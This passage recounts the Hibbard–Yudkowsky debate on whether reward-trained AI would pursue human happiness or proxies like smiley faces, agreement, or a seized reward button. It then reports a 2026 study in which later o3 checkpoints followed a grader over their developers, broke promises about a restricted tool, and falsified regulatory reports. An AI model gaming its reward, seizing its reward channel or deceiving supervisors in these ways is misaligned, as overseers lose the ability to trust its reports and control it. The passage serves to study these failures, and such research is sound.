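Yudkowsky objected that the AI could satisfy Hibbard's rule with "euphoride", an imaginary drug, or with quintillions of microscopic mannequins that looked happy. The AI would seem to work until it was able to replace people.

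Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine looks ahead. It would learn that lasting happiness comes from things like family, freedom and meaningful work, and that addiction makes people miserable. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple reward to him, yet he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Planning ahead deters the machine from drugging people only if the drug lowers later rewards. Suppose, with made-up figures, that γ in the formula for adding up rewards is 0.99 per day, and that a drug earns 10 points today but loses 2 points on each of the next 30 days. The total is about −42, so a machine that plans ahead won't give people the drug. But if the drug has no after-effects and people look delighted for the rest of their lives, planning ahead makes it more attractive. Planning ahead also gives the machine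 no reason to reject the mannequins, which would go on looking happy for as long as they lasted. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, so he wouldn't replace her with a doll.

### The critique of Collective Volition

Yudkowsky used tiny smiley faces as an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his 2004 plan to have an AI work out what humanity would want. Hibbard published a critique of the plan in December 2005. He was glad the undefined words were gone and thought the plan now resembled his own. Both plans would have a machine observe people, predict what was good for them in the long run and combine the results.

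Hibbard still thought SIAI's plan ignored politics. If SIAI came close to succeeding, he expected the American government to take over, as it had silenced George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. He also doubted that predictions of what humanity would want would converge on a single answer. If they didn't, SIAI's system would not create a superintelligent mind, and somebody else would build one another way. His objection based on Gödel's theorem resembled Leitl's, and the same reply applies, since SIAI needed a proof about only one design.

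Hibbard also pointed out that Yudkowsky was inconsistent in ridiculing plans that relied on recognising smiles while expecting his own system to notice if people were screaming. Any AI that learns from people has to identify people and their reactions, so Yudkowsky's plan needed many of the same concepts. But his system would treat a scream as evidence that something is wrong, so unlike an AI punished by screams, it would gain nothing by gagging the person.

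### What the AI can recognise and what it wants

In his 2006 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled". He called the scenario inconsistent because it assumed that a machine intelligent enough to rule the world could not tell a picture from a person.

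Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell them apart. Two different images contain different data, so even a simple program can do that. He was asking which images the AI would count as examples of the thing it wanted. Suppose its training examples include smiling people, dogs, cats and boats, but no molecular smiley faces. At least two rules fit everything it has seen:

| | In the training examples? | Rule A: smiling people count | Rule B: anything smile-shaped counts |
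|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Yes | Counts | Counts |
| Dog, cat or boat | Yes | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Molecular smiley face | No | Doesn't count | Counts |

More computing power doesn't select the right rule, because the examples don't determine it. A picture with three black-or-white pixels can take 2³ = 8 forms, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort those into "smile" and "not a smile". After a teacher labels five of the eight forms, 2³ = 8 of the 256 ways still fit. With real photographs, the number that still fit is far larger, and the outcome depends on which rules the learner tends to favour.

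*Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's later essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a story he admitted might not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly sorted 100 photographs it had never seen. It then failed completely for the Pentagon. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test photographs had the same flaw, so the test didn't reveal it.

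Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what a human is, and that an AI would learn to classify things as they do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. He also complained in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one simple kind of neural network. He described reinforcement learning as only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them.

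Hibbard was right that one network's failure doesn't discredit the whole framework. But if motives are separate from means, improving the means doesn't correct a bad motive. He himself had written in 2003 that "values and intelligence are independent".

Hibbard's charge of inconsistency also fails against his own 2001 design, in which relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness and the builders then hard-wire the result into a much cleverer one. The cleverer machine could understand that a smiley face isn't a person and still find it rewarding, just as someone who knows that saccharin isn't sugar still finds it sweet. Yudkowsky made this point by saying that because "the AI *is* the code", nobody hands the AI its code to look over and return if it is wrong.

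Yudkowsky had established that training examples don't determine what a reward will apply to in new circumstances, and that the AI's intelligence won't automatically correct the result. But smiley faces were only one of a great many things the reward might apply to, and he hadn't shown that it would apply to them. Hibbard had made a good case that a superintelligence could learn what people mean by "human" and "happy", but he hadn't shown that his machine would pursue what those words refer to.

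### Hibbard's revisions

By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition. In a 2004 paper he had proposed two simultaneous learning processes. The first keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises. The second learns how to act, and its reward is happiness as defined by the first.

This was an improvement, because people could correct the AI's idea of happiness as new cases came up. Yudkowsky thought it had the same flaw as before, because an AI that sought agreement instead of smiles could fill space with tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" Letting the people the AI currently recognises act as judges adds another danger. If the AI mistakes something agreeable for a person, that thing's responses will influence what the AI recognises as a person next.

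Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version with six conditions, including treating every dead person as maximally unhappy, so that the AI would have no motive to kill the miserable, and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". Most of the conditions do concern how to add up happiness once the AI has identified it correctly. Another required the AI to recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, which assumed much of what Yudkowsky disputed.

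*Magical Categories* adds that even a perfect concept of a smile wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard wanted happiness and treated smiles as a sign of it, so this is a danger only if the AI's reward depends on smiles, as it did in his 2001 design.

Hibbard no longer thought anyone should build a superintelligence based on his 2001 paper, and said he would intervene if somebody tried. He considered his newer ideas "more likely" to produce a friendly AI. He didn't believe in proofs of permanent friendliness, so he thought a better chance was about as much as anyone could offer.

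### The 2012 dialogue

Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed the same issues more calmly in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed but answered that "capability does not imply motivation", since a machine could learn what people value and use that knowledge to manipulate them.

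By then, Hibbard had come to see a problem with the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which the reward reaches the program from outside. If the programmers deliver the reward by pressing a button, a capable AI may prefer seizing the button to pleasing them, as in Yudkowsky's 2005 example. Hibbard was now working on agents that would instead use their own model of the world to calculate how good an outcome is. Seizing the button wouldn't make the people in that model happier, so such an agent would have no reason to do it. But the model has to correctly identify who counts as a person, and Muehlhauser asked whether that included uploads, anencephalic infants or people with heavily enhanced brains.

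Hibbard thought nobody would find a perfect way to combine people's values, but a range of ways would be adequate. He argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so an AI built in one of those ways would avoid it. Muehlhauser objected that many people believe in fates worse than death, and that some philosophers think it would be better if nobody existed. An AI could also avoid extinction by keeping everyone alive in a zoo. Hibbard changed his description of extinction from "maximally" bad to "nearly" maximally bad, and said he was more concerned about other threats.

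Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem and attributed the remaining disagreement to intuition. He worried most about an AI that accurately knows the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominates everyone else for their benefit. To build such an AI, the masters' engineers would have to solve much of the problem that Muehlhauser considered so hard.

### Whose approval a trained model seeks

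In 2026 researchers tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model its designers' aim or the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. The two are hard to separate, since a model with either motive behaves well whenever the grader rewards what the designers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

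1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. These described a grader that prefers one style of programming and users, or OpenAI's leaders, who prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a particular style.

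A model that follows the grader will switch styles between the two copies to match the grader's preference. The documents had to describe someone who disagreed with the grader, because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

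They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. It also describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. The model noticed a stray piece of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

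These results support Yudkowsky on the point where he and Hibbard disagreed. The later model had learned both what its developers wanted and what the grader rewarded, and it could tell them apart. When they conflicted, it usually followed the grader. The model understood the situation but had the wrong motive, a combination Hibbard had tended to treat as a contradiction.

Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Their experiments don't show that a model would fill space with smiley faces, or even that it wants approval for its own sake, since it might seek approval to protect some other goal. They tested coding and a few cases of honesty, on versions of o3 that the public never used. The documents may also have had side effects, since the earlier version broke its promise less often after reading either set, perhaps because both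 drew attention to honesty.

No one tested Hibbard's own proposal either, because these graders scored completed tasks, not human happiness. His 2004 revision is the version most vulnerable to the results because it rewards the AI's idea of happiness when people agree with it, and a model that seeks approval could learn to win agreement without making anyone happy.

The results also strengthen his argument about politics. Whether the later version of o3 kept its promise depended largely on what it believed its training rewarded, even when it believed the company's leaders wanted the opposite. If more capable models behave the same way, the public has reason to care about what companies reward in training as well as the values they announce.
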